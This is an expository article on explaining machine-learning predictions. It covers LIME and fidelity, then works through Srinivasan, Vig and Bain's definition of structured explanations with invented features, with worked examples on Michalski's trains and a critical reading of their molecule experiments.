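# Structured and unstructured explanations of model predictions: when an explanation may use newly invented features

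## Predictions, features and explanations

A machine-learning model takes a description of a case and predicts something about it, such as whether an email is spam, a patient has the flu, or a molecule causes cancer. Deep neural networks compute their predictions from so many learned numbers, often millions, that nobody can find the reason for a particular prediction by inspecting the network. An explanation is a separate, much shorter account of how the prediction depends on the properties of the case.

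An explanation of a model's prediction can use only terms fixed beforehand, or it can define new terms and reach the prediction through them. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, called the first kind "unstructured" and the second "structured". Both words already appear in the paper's preprint, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018). The explanations in the paper were logical rules. The networks they explained mostly classified molecules, but Srinivasan, Vig and Bain note that the method applies to any opaque model with inputs of the same type.

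Those inputs are features, which are properties that have a value for every case, such as the age of a patient, the brightness of a pixel, or whether the word "free" occurs in an email. Srinivasan and colleagues use only features with a yes-or-no value, such as whether a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. A molecule's feature vector is the list of all its yes-or-no values, and the network receives no other information about the molecule.

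The features in an explanation need not be the ones the model uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separated the two because a model's features are often unreadable. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, while its explanation is based only on which words are present. An image model may use three colour values per pixel, while its explanation may be based on "super-pixels", connected patches of similar pixels that are each either present or greyed out.

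### A readable stand-in near one case

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues built on this separation is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It starts from a concession: no readable model may be able to imitate a complex one everywhere, but a simple one may imitate it well enough around a single case. For that case LIME

1. describes it in readable features, such as the words of a document;
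2. makes many altered copies, each with some of the words removed;
3. asks the opaque model for its prediction on every copy;
4. fits a simple model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The simple model is the explanation. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Formally, LIME picks

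$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the opaque model, *x* the case, *G* a family of simple models such as short weighted lists or small decision trees, and *π* a measure of closeness to *x*. The term *L* is large when *g* departs from *f* near *x*, and *Ω* is large when *g* is complicated. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of words.

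One of their experiments shows how this helps. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations consisted only of patches of the image, and the participants supplied the word "snow" themselves.

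LIME is now ten years old, and its weaknesses are well documented. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counts 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025 and sorts its known problems into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Some of these problems come from the random copies, which can make two runs on the same case give different explanations. Others come from how "near" is defined. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, and that the width of the neighbourhood is hard to set when there are many features. Researchers still build on LIME, mostly by replacing parts of it.

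### Fidelity

A stand-in is worth having only if it behaves like the model it stands in for, and the usual name for how far it does so is fidelity. Srinivasan and colleagues define it by counting. Take the case to be explained and collect its neighbourhood, which in their experiments means the training cases whose feature vectors differ from its own in at most five places (or, in a second round, ten). Ask the model for a prediction on each neighbour, and check whether the explanation gives the same verdict:

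$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{neighbours on which explanation and model agree}}{\text{all neighbours}}$$

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the proposed explanation is the rule "a patient has the flu if she is sneezing and has a headache". Among ten similar patients, the model predicts flu for six. The rule predicts flu for five of those six and for one of the other four. The rule therefore matches the model on five patients with a flu prediction and three without one, or eight out of ten, so its fidelity is 0.8.

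That calculation does not depend on who actually had the flu. If laboratory tests showed that the model was right about only five of the ten patients, the fidelity would still be 0.8. The rule, which disagrees with the model on two patients, could be right about three, five or seven of the ten, depending on whether the model was right about both, one or neither of those two. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, so a faithful explanation of a bad model reproduces its mistakes (the snow, for instance).

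Explanations can be faithful to an inaccurate model on real data too. When predicting whether chemicals cause cancer, the network of Srinivasan and colleagues had an accuracy of only 0.68, yet the rules explaining its predictions had a mean fidelity of 0.99. I would not read too much into the 0.99, because the neighbourhoods held about three molecules on average, and it is easy to agree with a model on so few. With wider neighbourhoods of about 27 molecules, fidelity fell to 0.92, which is still far above the network's accuracy.

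Other papers measure fidelity on a continuous scale. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses *R*², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the stand-in reproduces. So does *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a short study that directly tests the gap between model and truth. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions across the whole dataset rather than just near one case. The formula had a fidelity of 0.92 but scored 0.67 against the actual costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data. These figures come with no spread over repeated runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

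High fidelity also does not show that the model relied on the features the explanation mentions, because two quite different rules can give the same prediction for every neighbour. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that agreement on predictions does not imply agreement on which parts of the input mattered.

### Rules, and Michalski's trains

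Most explanations in the following sections have the same form as the flu rule above: a conclusion, the word "if", and a list of conditions that must all hold. Logicians write the conclusion on the left, an arrow for "if", and commas for "and". The standard test problem for such rules is a puzzle that Ryszard Michalski posed in 1983. The task is to find a rule that distinguishes a group of eastbound toy trains from a group of westbound ones. Each train has several cars, which differ in length, shape, number of wheels and load.

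Srinivasan and colleagues use this rule as their example of an unstructured explanation, here with words in place of their numbered features:

```
eastbound(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x),
               three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)
```

In words: train *x* is eastbound if it has a short car, a closed car, a three-wheeled car and a car with a triangular load. These may be four different cars. A train with a short open car and a long closed car meets the first two conditions, although none of its cars is both short and closed. (Srinivasan and colleagues blur this once, in an early example where they rewrite "has a car that is short and closed" as two separate features. The rewritten rule is weaker.)

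The same explanation in structured form takes three rules:

```
eastbound(x) ← A(x), B(x)
A(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x)
B(x) ← three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)
```

*A* and *B* are invented features. They were first defined in this explanation and have no meaning beyond the two lines that define them. Substituting those definitions into the top line gives the four-condition rule again, so the two versions classify every possible train the same way. Their fidelity is therefore equal for any model and any neighbourhood. The next section states which replacements have this property.

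### What counts as predefined

The four conditions in the trains rule are predefined features because their definitions were available before anyone built the explanation. The background vocabulary is the set of features and relations available at that point, and "predefined" and "invented" have meaning only once its contents are specified.

A lactone ring is a ring of atoms in which an oxygen atom sits next to a carbon atom that is double-bonded to a second oxygen. Srinivasan and colleagues expect a chemist's system to define it in the background vocabulary, so a rule that mentions a lactone ring uses a predefined feature. If a system's vocabulary includes only atoms and bonds, an explanation for the same molecule must define the ring before mentioning it, which makes the ring an invented feature.

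Whether a feature counts as invented also depends on the background vocabulary, which can change. In a variant of the trains problem, Srinivasan and colleagues suppose that an expert considers short, closed cars especially important, and they add "has a short, closed car" to the vocabulary. The term would have been invented if an explanation had introduced it, but now that it is in the vocabulary, any later rule can use it and remain unstructured.

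Some vocabularies are too limited for either form of explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". The presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain this label. Grouping the super-pixels under new names would not help, because no combination of present and absent super-pixels amounts to a brown tint. The explanation needs a new basic term that cannot be defined using the existing ones.

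"Structured" has several other related meanings. Structured data are arranged in tables with fixed columns, and a structured report has prescribed headings; either could be accompanied by a structured or an unstructured explanation. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets in language processing, uses "structured explanation" for explanations in natural language that are not entirely free-form, and adds that the term has no single common definition in that field. An explanation could be structured in that sense without using any invented features. The "structured induction" of the 1980s, in which a human expert divided a chess problem into sub-concepts before a program learned rules for each, is closer to the meaning used here.

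### Fidelity, compactness and comprehensibility

The two versions of the trains rule have the same fidelity, so a choice between them has to rest on something else. One criterion could be compactness, the total length of an explanation including the definitions of its invented features. The unstructured version is more compact, with four conditions rather than six. The structured version's top line has only two conditions, but a reader can't use it without knowing what *A* and *B* mean. An invented feature that occurs in many rules can save more length than its definition adds, but *A* and *B* each occur only once in this explanation.

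An explanation is comprehensible to the extent that people who have studied it can accurately answer questions about new cases. Length is at best a rough guide to this. Ribeiro and colleagues use it when they limit the number of words or the depth of a tree, reasonably arguing that nobody can take in hundreds of weighted features at once. They add that the audience matters too, since a small network of probabilities may suit a specialist but baffle a layman. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a readable rule can still be incomprehensible. They did not test their own rules on readers, and they leave a domain expert's comparison of structured and unstructured explanations to future work.

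An explanation also doesn't become more faithful by making sense to people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and treat fidelity and parsimony, their word for brevity, as separate goals. They also stress that technically correct explanations are not necessarily plausible to people, or plausible ones correct. When an explanation looks odd, a reader often cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model is. For example, a faithful explanation of the wolf classifier looks odd because it points at the snow, while a false one that pointed at the ears and muzzle would look much more plausible.

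## The exact definition: folding and unfolding rules

The two versions of the trains rule differ only in that one names two pairs of conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues defined structured explanations so that each one differs from some unstructured explanation only in this way, and a mechanical substitution turns either into the other.

The definition starts from a broad notion of explanation, in which a set of rules explains a prediction if the prediction follows logically from those rules plus the definitions in the background vocabulary. A single rule for "eastbound" explains the prediction for a particular train whenever the train meets all the rule's conditions. Any non-empty selection of the features that are true of the train can serve as those conditions, and in one chemical example the molecule had 397 true features to select from. Most such selections are poor explanations, and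 fidelity is used to sort them.

An explanation is unstructured if it consists of a single rule and every condition in that rule is a predefined feature. It is structured if it consists of a top rule and some definitions, and

1. every condition in the top rule is an invented feature;
2. each of these invented features has exactly one defining rule, and there are no further rules;
3. each definition comes down, after substitution, to a list of predefined features;
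4. at least one invented feature combines two or more predefined features.

The words "after substitution" are there because one invented feature may appear in the definition of another. In an example from the paper, one invented feature combines "has a short car" with a second, which itself combines "has a three-wheeled car" and "has a triangular load". Substituting the second definition into the first leaves only three predefined features, so the requirement holds.

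Some explanations fall between the two definitions:

```
eastbound(x) ← A(x), three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)
A(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x)
```

The top rule mixes one invented feature with two predefined ones. The preprint by Srinivasan and colleagues collects the leftover conditions into a new feature, which here is *B*, so the result is again the fully structured version. If only one condition is left over, the new feature is a second name for it. For that case, the journal version has a shorter "semi-structured" form that keeps the condition in the top rule under its original name. (The step that produces this form is an unfolding, although a footnote in the paper calls it a folding.) So the first requirement is mostly a matter of grouping and naming conditions, and the definition is narrower than the sense of "structured" that requires only one invented feature anywhere.

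### Folding and unfolding the train rule

Folding and unfolding come from logic programming, where a program is a set of rules and programmers rewrite the rules to make the program faster without changing its answers. Pettorossi and Proietti (1996), in *Developing correct and efficient logic programs by transformation*, use these steps to turn a program that goes through a list twice into one that goes through it once. Explanations use the same steps for a different purpose.

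Folding starts from the single rule with its four conditions: short car, closed car, three-wheeled car and triangular load.

1. Write a definition for a new name: `A(x) ← short_car(x), closed_car(x)`.
2. Find those two conditions in the eastbound rule and put `A(x)` in their place. The rule is now `eastbound(x) ← A(x), three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)`, the mixed case from above.
3. Write a second definition: `B(x) ← three_wheeled_car(x), triangular_load(x)`.
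4. Put `B(x)` in place of the remaining two conditions, which leaves `eastbound(x) ← A(x), B(x)`.

Unfolding reverses folding. It replaces `A(x)` in the top rule with the right-hand side of the rule that has `A(x)` on its left, and does the same for `B(x)`. The top rule now has its four original conditions and no longer mentions *A* or *B*, so we can delete their definitions.

### When folding is correct

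Folding can still change which trains a rule covers. If *A* already had another rule, `A(x) ← long_car(x)`, then replacing "short car, closed car" with *A* would let in trains that merely have a long car. Folding therefore needs a name with a single defining rule, and the simplest way to ensure this is to use a name that occurs nowhere else.

Variables are another source of error. The feature `short_car(x)` hides a second variable, because its own definition is `has_car(x,y), short(y)`: there is some car *y* that belongs to train *x* and is short. Now take a rule whose conditions are

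```
has_car(x,y), short(y), closed(y)
```

which requires one car to be both short and closed. Folding the first two conditions into `short_car(x)` leaves `closed(y)` behind, and nothing now connects *y* with the short car, or even with the train. *Transformations of Logic Programs with Goals as Arguments* states the condition that prevents this. If a variable occurs only on the right-hand side of the definition, then its counterpart in the rule must occur only inside the group of conditions that the new name replaces. Srinivasan and colleagues have a version of the same condition, and their early example that splits "short and closed" into two features breaks it.

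The third error is to fold a definition with itself. *Analysis and Transformation of Constrained Horn Clauses for Program Verification* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which *p* is a fact and the only rule for *q* is "*q* if *p*", so *q* follows. Folding that rule with itself produces "*q* if *q*", and *q* no longer follows. The same mistake would turn the definition of *A* into `A(x) ← A(x)`, after which no train would be eastbound. Pettorossi and Proietti prevent this by folding only rules that are not definitions. Srinivasan and colleagues' four folding conditions do not exclude this case, so their claim that folding is always correct is slightly too strong. Their own procedure is safe because it folds only the top rule.

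Folding the train rule passes all these tests. *A* and *B* are new names with one rule each, *x* is the only variable, and only the top rule changes. Folding any unstructured explanation also passes them, however its conditions are grouped.

### Why the derivable facts stay the same

The least model of a set of rules is the set of all facts derivable from them. To compute it, we start with no facts, add the conclusion of every rule whose conditions already hold, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. De Angelis and colleagues describe this procedure in general form.

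If a train *t1* meets all four conditions, the unstructured version adds `eastbound(t1)` in the round after the four features are in the set. The structured version adds `A(t1)` and `B(t1)` in that round, and `eastbound(t1)` one round later. If a train *t2* meets every condition except having a triangular load, the structured version adds `A(t2)` but never `B(t2)`, and neither version ever adds `eastbound(t2)`.

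The two least models are not identical, because only one of them contains facts about *A* and *B*. De Angelis and colleagues note that correct folding and unfolding guarantee that the models agree on the names both versions share. Srinivasan and colleagues make the models identical by adding the definitions of *A* and *B* to the unstructured version, even though it doesn't need them.

### Why fidelity cannot change

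Srinivasan and colleagues prove from this that structuring leaves fidelity unchanged. In the trains example the proof goes as follows.

1. *A* and *B* are new names, so no background definition mentions them. Adding their definitions leaves the predefined features of every train as they were.
2. `A(t)` is derivable for a train *t* exactly when *t* has a short car and a closed car, because *A* has only one rule. In the same way, `B(t)` is derivable exactly when *t* has a three-wheeled car and a triangular load.
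3. The structured version classifies *t* as eastbound exactly when `A(t)` and `B(t)` are both derivable, and therefore exactly when all four conditions hold. That is also exactly when the unstructured version classifies *t* as eastbound.
4. The model's prediction for *t* does not depend on the explanation, and neither does the neighbourhood. Both versions therefore agree with the model on the same neighbours.
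5. Fidelity is the share of such neighbours, so it is the same for both.

Nothing in the argument depends on there being four conditions or two groups.

Step 4 assumes that distances between trains depend only on the predefined features. Adding *A* and *B* to the feature vectors would change those distances. For example, if two trains both have a closed car and differ only in whether they have a short car, their vectors would differ in two places, because *A* would differ too. Some neighbours could then drop out of the neighbourhood, and the two explanations being compared would no longer explain the same set of predictions.

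Fidelity therefore gives no basis for choosing between an unstructured explanation and a structured version of it. The same is true of any other score that depends only on how an explanation classifies cases, such as its accuracy against the true labels. Every structured explanation also unfolds into an unstructured one with the same fidelity, so both forms have the same maximum fidelity.

This lets Srinivasan and colleagues search much less. They first look for the single rules with the highest fidelity, and only then consider how to group the conditions of those rules. Grouping needs a different criterion, so they use an expert's ranking of how relevant the background terms are.

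### Counting the structured versions

The procedure for building a structured explanation divides the conditions of the single rule into at least two blocks and defines one new feature for each block. At least one block must contain two or more conditions. The procedure does not specify which division to use.

Four conditions can form two blocks in seven ways: four of these set one condition apart from the other three, and three make two pairs. They can form three blocks in six ways, one for each pair of conditions that could share a block. That makes 13 structured versions of the train rule. In general, the number of ways to divide *n* things into blocks is the Bell number *B*<sub>*n*</sub>. Two of these divisions are useless here, the one with everything in a single block and the one with every condition on its own, which leaves

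$$B_n-2$$

structured versions.

| Conditions in the single rule | Ways to divide them | Structured versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 52 | 50 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 115,973 |

All the versions in a row have the same fidelity, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them. For one prediction about whether a chemical causes cancer, Srinivasan and colleagues give an explanation with five conditions and three structured versions of it, and all four have a fidelity of 1.0. They considered only divisions into two blocks, of which there are 15 for five conditions. A rule with two conditions has only one such division, so this problem doesn't arise.

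These counts are for the procedure, and the definition itself allows more explanations. Under the definition, blocks can overlap, so "has a closed car" could appear in the definitions of both *A* and *B*, and unfolding would list it twice. The definition also allows a single invented feature that covers all four conditions, which amounts to a second name for "eastbound". The procedure rules this out by requiring at least two blocks.

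### Hard cases

Renaming, where every invented feature is just a new name for an existing one, is the only case that the proof covers but the definition excludes. Suppose that *A* means "has a short car", *B* means "has a closed car", and the top rule is `eastbound(x) ← A(x), B(x)`. Folding and unfolding still work and fidelity stays the same, but neither *A* nor *B* combines existing features, so the explanation fails the fourth requirement. The exclusion is rather narrow, because one invented feature that combines others is enough to avoid it. If *B* meant "has a closed car and a triangular load", the explanation would count as structured, even though *A* would still be only a second name for "has a short car".

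The definition does not require an invented feature to occur more than once, and every feature that the procedure constructs occurs just once in the top rule.

Features defined by "or" are outside the definition, and here something real is lost. Take a feature *C* that is true of a train with a short car or a triangular load:

```
eastbound(x) ← C(x)
C(x) ← short_car(x)
C(x) ← triangular_load(x)
```

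*C* has two defining rules, so the second requirement fails. Unfolding is still correct, but it has to use every rule for *C*, as in Pettorossi and Proietti's version of the operation. This produces two eastbound rules, one for short cars and one for triangular loads. An unstructured explanation may contain only one rule, so the explanation with *C* has no unstructured counterpart, and the claim that the two forms can reach the same fidelity no longer holds.

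Four trains show the difference. One has a short car and a triangular load, one has only the short car, one has only the triangular load, and one has neither. The model predicts "eastbound" for the first three. With only these two features, the best single rule (short car alone, or triangular load alone) agrees with the model on three of the four trains, a fidelity of 0.75. The explanation with *C* agrees on all four. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that a single rule cannot always match the model on a whole neighbourhood. Their invented features cannot help with this because each one only abbreviates a list of conditions joined by "and".

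The argument extends to "or" if the comparison is with a set of rules instead of a single rule. In *Unfold/Fold Transformations For Definite Clause Programs*, Gergatsoulis and Katzouraki introduce a "simultaneous folding" that uses several defining rules at once to replace several rules with one, and they prove that it preserves the least model. Applying it to the two unfolded eastbound rules gives back the single rule with *C*. Fidelity is then the same before and after folding, by the same counting as in the proof.

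A recursive feature is one whose definition refers to itself. "Every car from this one to the end of the train is closed" is a natural example:

```
all_closed(y) ← last(y), closed(y)
all_closed(y) ← closed(y), next(y,z), all_closed(z)
```

`all_closed` holds of the last car if that car is closed, and of any other car if it is closed and `all_closed` holds of the next one. A rule for eastbound trains could use a feature that applies `all_closed` to the first car. The definition excludes this feature for two reasons. First, it needs two rules, since a recursive rule without a starting point would never apply to anything. Second, it never reduces to a list of predefined features. Unfolding gives one rule for trains with one car, another for trains with two cars, and so on. Each round leaves another `all_closed` to unfold, so the process never finishes unless the length of trains is limited.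 If no train has more than four cars, four rules are enough, and the case reduces to a long "or".

A recursive feature still has a clear meaning. De Angelis and colleagues give a pair of rules by which a property holds of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. The least model is infinite, but the rules determine exactly what it contains. So we can measure the fidelity of an explanation with a recursive feature on any neighbourhood. However, there is no finite explanation in predefined features to compare it with. The problem also goes away if the background vocabulary already contains `all_closed`.

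A learned numerical feature, such as the output of one unit inside a neural network, fails earlier. Its value on a given train might be 0.73, and the rules cannot use such a number. Choosing a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no feature, but it still has no defining rule to substitute for it, so the proof cannot get past its second step. If all the network's inputs are yes-or-no features, a definition exists in principle, because every yes-or-no function of such inputs can be written with "and", "or" and "not". But with thousands of inputs it could be far too long to write down, and the rules in the 2019 definition have neither "or" nor "not". The fidelity of an explanation that uses the unit can still be measured, as long as the unit can be run on each neighbour. Srinivasan (2022) instead uses networks whose explanations follow the way their features are composed from one another.

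## Choosing a grouping by relevance: the experiment on molecules

The 13 structured versions of the train rule all have the same fidelity, so Srinivasan and colleagues choose among them by relevance, meaning an expert's opinion of how much each background term matters to the problem. Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003) had already found, in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information*, that a program that learns logical rules can make good use of an expert's ordering of the background terms.

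Ross King was the expert on molecules for both papers. He thought that rules with more relevant terms are more probable, and that it matters whether the terms are related to each other. He complained that too many rules "mix apples and oranges together".

Fidelity still comes first, and relevance only breaks ties. A rule with a fidelity of 1.0 therefore beats a rule with 0.99, however irrelevant its terms are. Srinivasan and colleagues considered a Bayesian score that would trade fit against prior probability, but it requires a prior probability for every explanation, which a ranking of terms doesn't provide. The usual shortcut is to give longer explanations lower prior probabilities. They doubted that length was a good measure of relevance, so they didn't use compactness to choose between explanations.

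### From levels to an ordering

The expert gives each background term a level. For the trains, suppose that "short" and "closed" have level 2, the terms for wheels and loads have level 1, and the relation "has car" has no level. The relevance of a feature is the interval from the lowest to the highest level among the terms in its definition, so "has a short car" has relevance [2,2] and "has a three-wheeled car" has relevance [1,1]. The relevance of a group of conditions is the interval from the lowest to the highest level in the whole group.

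An unstructured explanation has a single group, and so a single interval. A structured explanation has one interval for each invented feature in its top rule, which makes its relevance a set of intervals. One interval is at least as high as another if both of its ends are:

$$[a,b]\preceq[c,d]\iff a\le c\ \text{and}\ b\le d$$

Some pairs are not comparable, such as [1,4] and [2,3]. For sets, the definition is

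$$S\preceq S'\iff\text{for every } I\in S\text{ there is a } J\in S'\text{ with } I\preceq J$$

and *S′* ranks strictly above *S* if this holds in one direction only.

| Explanation of "eastbound" | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Single rule with all four conditions | {[1,2]} |
| Short and closed; three-wheeled and triangular load | {[2,2], [1,1]} |
| Closed and three-wheeled; short and triangular load | {[1,2]} |

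The grouping in the second row ranks above the single rule, because [1,2] ⪯ [2,2] and there is nothing in {[1,2]} as high as [2,2]. The grouping in the third row mixes levels in both of its groups and gains nothing. (Srinivasan and colleagues write that ⪯ fails between the single rule and this grouping. That can't be right, since the two sets are identical, but their conclusion that the second row wins is correct.)

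Grouping can never lower relevance. A group that contains a condition from the rule's highest level has the same highest level as the whole rule, and its lowest level is at least as high as the rule's. No group can exceed the rule's highest level, so grouping can improve relevance only at the lower end. A grouping therefore ranks above its single rule exactly when at least one group contains no condition from the rule's lowest level.

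### One good group is enough

This is a weak requirement. Under the definition of ⪯, each interval in the lower-ranked set only needs a match in the higher-ranked one, so adding an interval to a set can never reduce its rank. A group with relevance [1,1] therefore doesn't lower the set's rank as long as some other group has high relevance.

Nine of the 13 structured versions of the train rule have a group with relevance [2,2]. These nine rank above the single rule and tie with each other. One is the tidy grouping from the table. Another puts "has a short car" in its own group and leaves the closed car, the three wheels and the triangular load together, which barely improves on the original list.

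Srinivasan and colleagues describe a good structuring as one whose intervals are all narrower than the single rule's interval. They assume that narrower intervals rank higher, but [1,1] is narrower than [1,2] and ranks below it.

### The search

For each prediction the program

1. lists the features that are true of the molecule;
2. searches through combinations of them and keeps the five single rules with the highest fidelity;
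3. tries to split the conditions of each maximal-fidelity rule into two groups, so that one group has higher relevance than the whole rule;
4. keeps the single rule if no such split exists.

The program splits the conditions greedily. It starts a group with the most relevant condition, adds others while the group still ranks above the single rule, and puts the rest in a second group. On the train rule, this produces the tidy grouping, with the short-car and closed-car conditions together, and adding a wheel or load condition would lower the group to [1,2]. The ordering ranks that grouping no higher than eight others, so the tidy result comes from how the program searches.

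### Seven sets of molecules

Srinivasan and colleagues ran the experiment on seven datasets. One is about mutagenesis (whether a compound causes mutations), one is about carcinogenesis, and one, DSSTox, is about toxicity. The other four, Amine, Choline, Scop and Toxic, compare Alzheimer's drugs. For each dataset, the researchers drew logical features at random and trained a neural network on them. The networks had roughly 200 to 7,100 inputs and three or four hidden layers of 6 to 15 units.

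They used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the molecules into ten parts and, for each part, trained a network on the other nine and explained its predictions for that part. Each molecule's neighbours were real molecules from the nine training parts, whereas random alterations of the kind LIME uses could have produced feature vectors that no real molecule has.

Where the table shows two numbers, the first is the average for neighbourhoods of up to five differing features and the second is for up to ten. The column on changed choices covers only neighbourhoods of up to five.

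| Dataset | Levels | Neighbours | Fidelity | Conditions | Relevance changed the choice | Structured explanation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 5 | 5 / 20 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1 / 2 | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Carcinogenesis | 4 | 3 / 27 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1 / 3 | 0.77 | 0.02 / 0.36 |
| Amine | 2 | 9 / 23 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 2 / 2 | 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Choline | 2 | 14 / 53 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 2 / 3 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
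| Scop | 2 | 8 / 26 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 2 / 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Toxic | 2 | 12 / 42 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 2 / 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DSSTox | 1 | 19 / 83 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 3 / 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Fidelity ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 in the smaller neighbourhoods and from 0.83 to 0.97 in the larger ones. High fidelity would be easy to reach if nearly all neighbours belonged to one class. Srinivasan and colleagues report class ratios to rule this out, and on most of the datasets the ratios support them. The exception is DSSTox, where one class outnumbers the other by nearly eight to one in the larger neighbourhoods. Always answering "negative" there would be right for about 88% of neighbours, slightly more than the 85% that the explanations reached.

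Relevance changed the choice of explanation for about four predictions in five on mutagenesis and carcinogenesis, for roughly a quarter to two fifths on the Alzheimer's datasets, and never on DSSTox, where all terms have the same level. From this Srinivasan and colleagues conjecture that relevance matters more when the expert uses more levels. (They count four levels for mutagenesis, but King's list has five.)

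The number of neighbours explains the pattern about as well as the number of levels does. With three neighbours, fidelity can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so there are often many rules tied for first place, and relevance breaks the tie. Carcinogenesis and mutagenesis have both the fewest neighbours and the most levels. Because few neighbours and many levels go together in the seven datasets, these results can't show which explanation is right, but rerunning mutagenesis with some of its levels merged could.

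A "changed choice" also need not involve grouping, since relevance may only have favoured one single rule over another with the same fidelity. In the smaller neighbourhoods the program chose a structured explanation for at most 2% of predictions on any dataset, so nearly all the changes there were swaps between single rules. The experiment is decent evidence that an expert's ranking can break ties between unstructured explanations, but it has much less to do with structure than the preceding definitions suggest.

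### Why structured explanations were so rare

Even with larger neighbourhoods, the program chose structured explanations for only 36% of predictions on carcinogenesis, 4% on mutagenesis and none elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the rules, which had only one to four conditions on average. Longer explanations are more likely to benefit from structuring, and a rule with fewer than three conditions has no structured version.

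Rule length can't be the whole reason, because the program never structured a DSSTox rule, even though these had four conditions on average. DSSTox has only one relevance level, so no group of conditions can rank above the whole rule. Choline and Toxic are harder to explain, because they have two levels and their rules averaged three conditions in the larger neighbourhoods. King gave level 1 to the substitutions on a drug's template and level 2 to chemical properties such as size and polarity. Those properties belong to the substituted parts, so a feature probably has to mention a substitution before a property. Every feature's interval would then start at 1, and no grouping could gain anything. Single rules could still differ, some having [1,1] and others [1,2], which fits the changed choices on these datasets.

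### One carcinogenesis prediction

The paper's worked example is a molecule that the network correctly classified as positive. Of the network's 2,196 input features, 397 were true of this molecule. A single rule with five conditions explains the prediction. King's levels for this problem are 1 for atoms and bonds, 2 for functional groups and rings, 3 for known warning signs of carcinogenicity, and 4 for the results of genetic tests.

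| | Condition | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | A hydrogen atom of type 3 with a charge of at least 0.115 | [1,1] |
| *c* | A carbon atom of type 22 with a charge of at least −0.111 | [1,1] |
| *r* | A non-aromatic six-membered ring with an atom other than carbon, and a positive Ames test | [2,4] |
| *s* | A negative *Salmonella* test and a positive mouse lymphoma test | [4,4] |
| *t* | A negative chromosome aberration test, a positive mouse lymphoma test and a positive sister chromatid exchange test | [4,4] |

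The single rule has relevance {[1,4]}. The paper's three structured versions of it all have relevance {[4,4], [1,4]}. One separates *t* from the other four conditions, another separates *s*, and the third puts *s* and *t* together.

In each version the top rule shrinks from five conditions to two, but the definitions contain all five original conditions, so the whole explanation grows from five conditions to seven. Two of the three versions also have an invented feature that is only a second name for *s* or *t*. The paper's main text shows the version that separates *t*. Srinivasan and colleagues comment that structuring has grouped the highly relevant test results and separated out the conditions that mix levels, but that describes the third version. In the version they show, *s* is still grouped with the atoms, although it consists entirely of test results.

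Working through all 15 ways of putting the five conditions into two groups shows what the ordering is doing:

- Three rank highest, and these are the three versions in the paper.
- Four come next, because they have a group with relevance [2,4].
- Eight separate *h* from *c* and are tied with the single rule.

A chemist dividing the list by hand would probably put the two atom conditions in one group and the three conditions with test results in the other. That grouping has relevance {[1,1], [2,4]}, so it ranks among the four in the middle, below a version that only renames *t*. The greedy search should also return this grouping if it works as Srinivasan and colleagues describe, because adding *r* to *s* and *t* gives [2,4], which is still above [1,4]. The versions they list must therefore have come from some other procedure.

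The paper's remark about narrow intervals suggests a better criterion, which is to count how many levels each group spans beyond its lowest, add up the counts, and choose the grouping with the lowest total. The atoms-and-tests grouping scores 0 + 2 = 2, the three versions in the paper score 3 each, and no other division into two groups scores as low as 2. The tidy grouping likewise has the lowest total among the two-group versions of the train rule. One drawback is that this criterion treats the steps between levels as equal, while King supplied only the order of the levels.

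### What the expert could tell from it

Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the domain expert correctly identified this molecule's class when he saw the symbolic explanation. But this was one molecule with two possible classes, so a guess had an even chance of being right. They also don't specify whether he saw the single rule or a structured version, so the anecdote isn't evidence for choosing one over the other.

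Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure comprehensibility. They concede that building in an expert's preferences does not ensure that the expert will understand the result.

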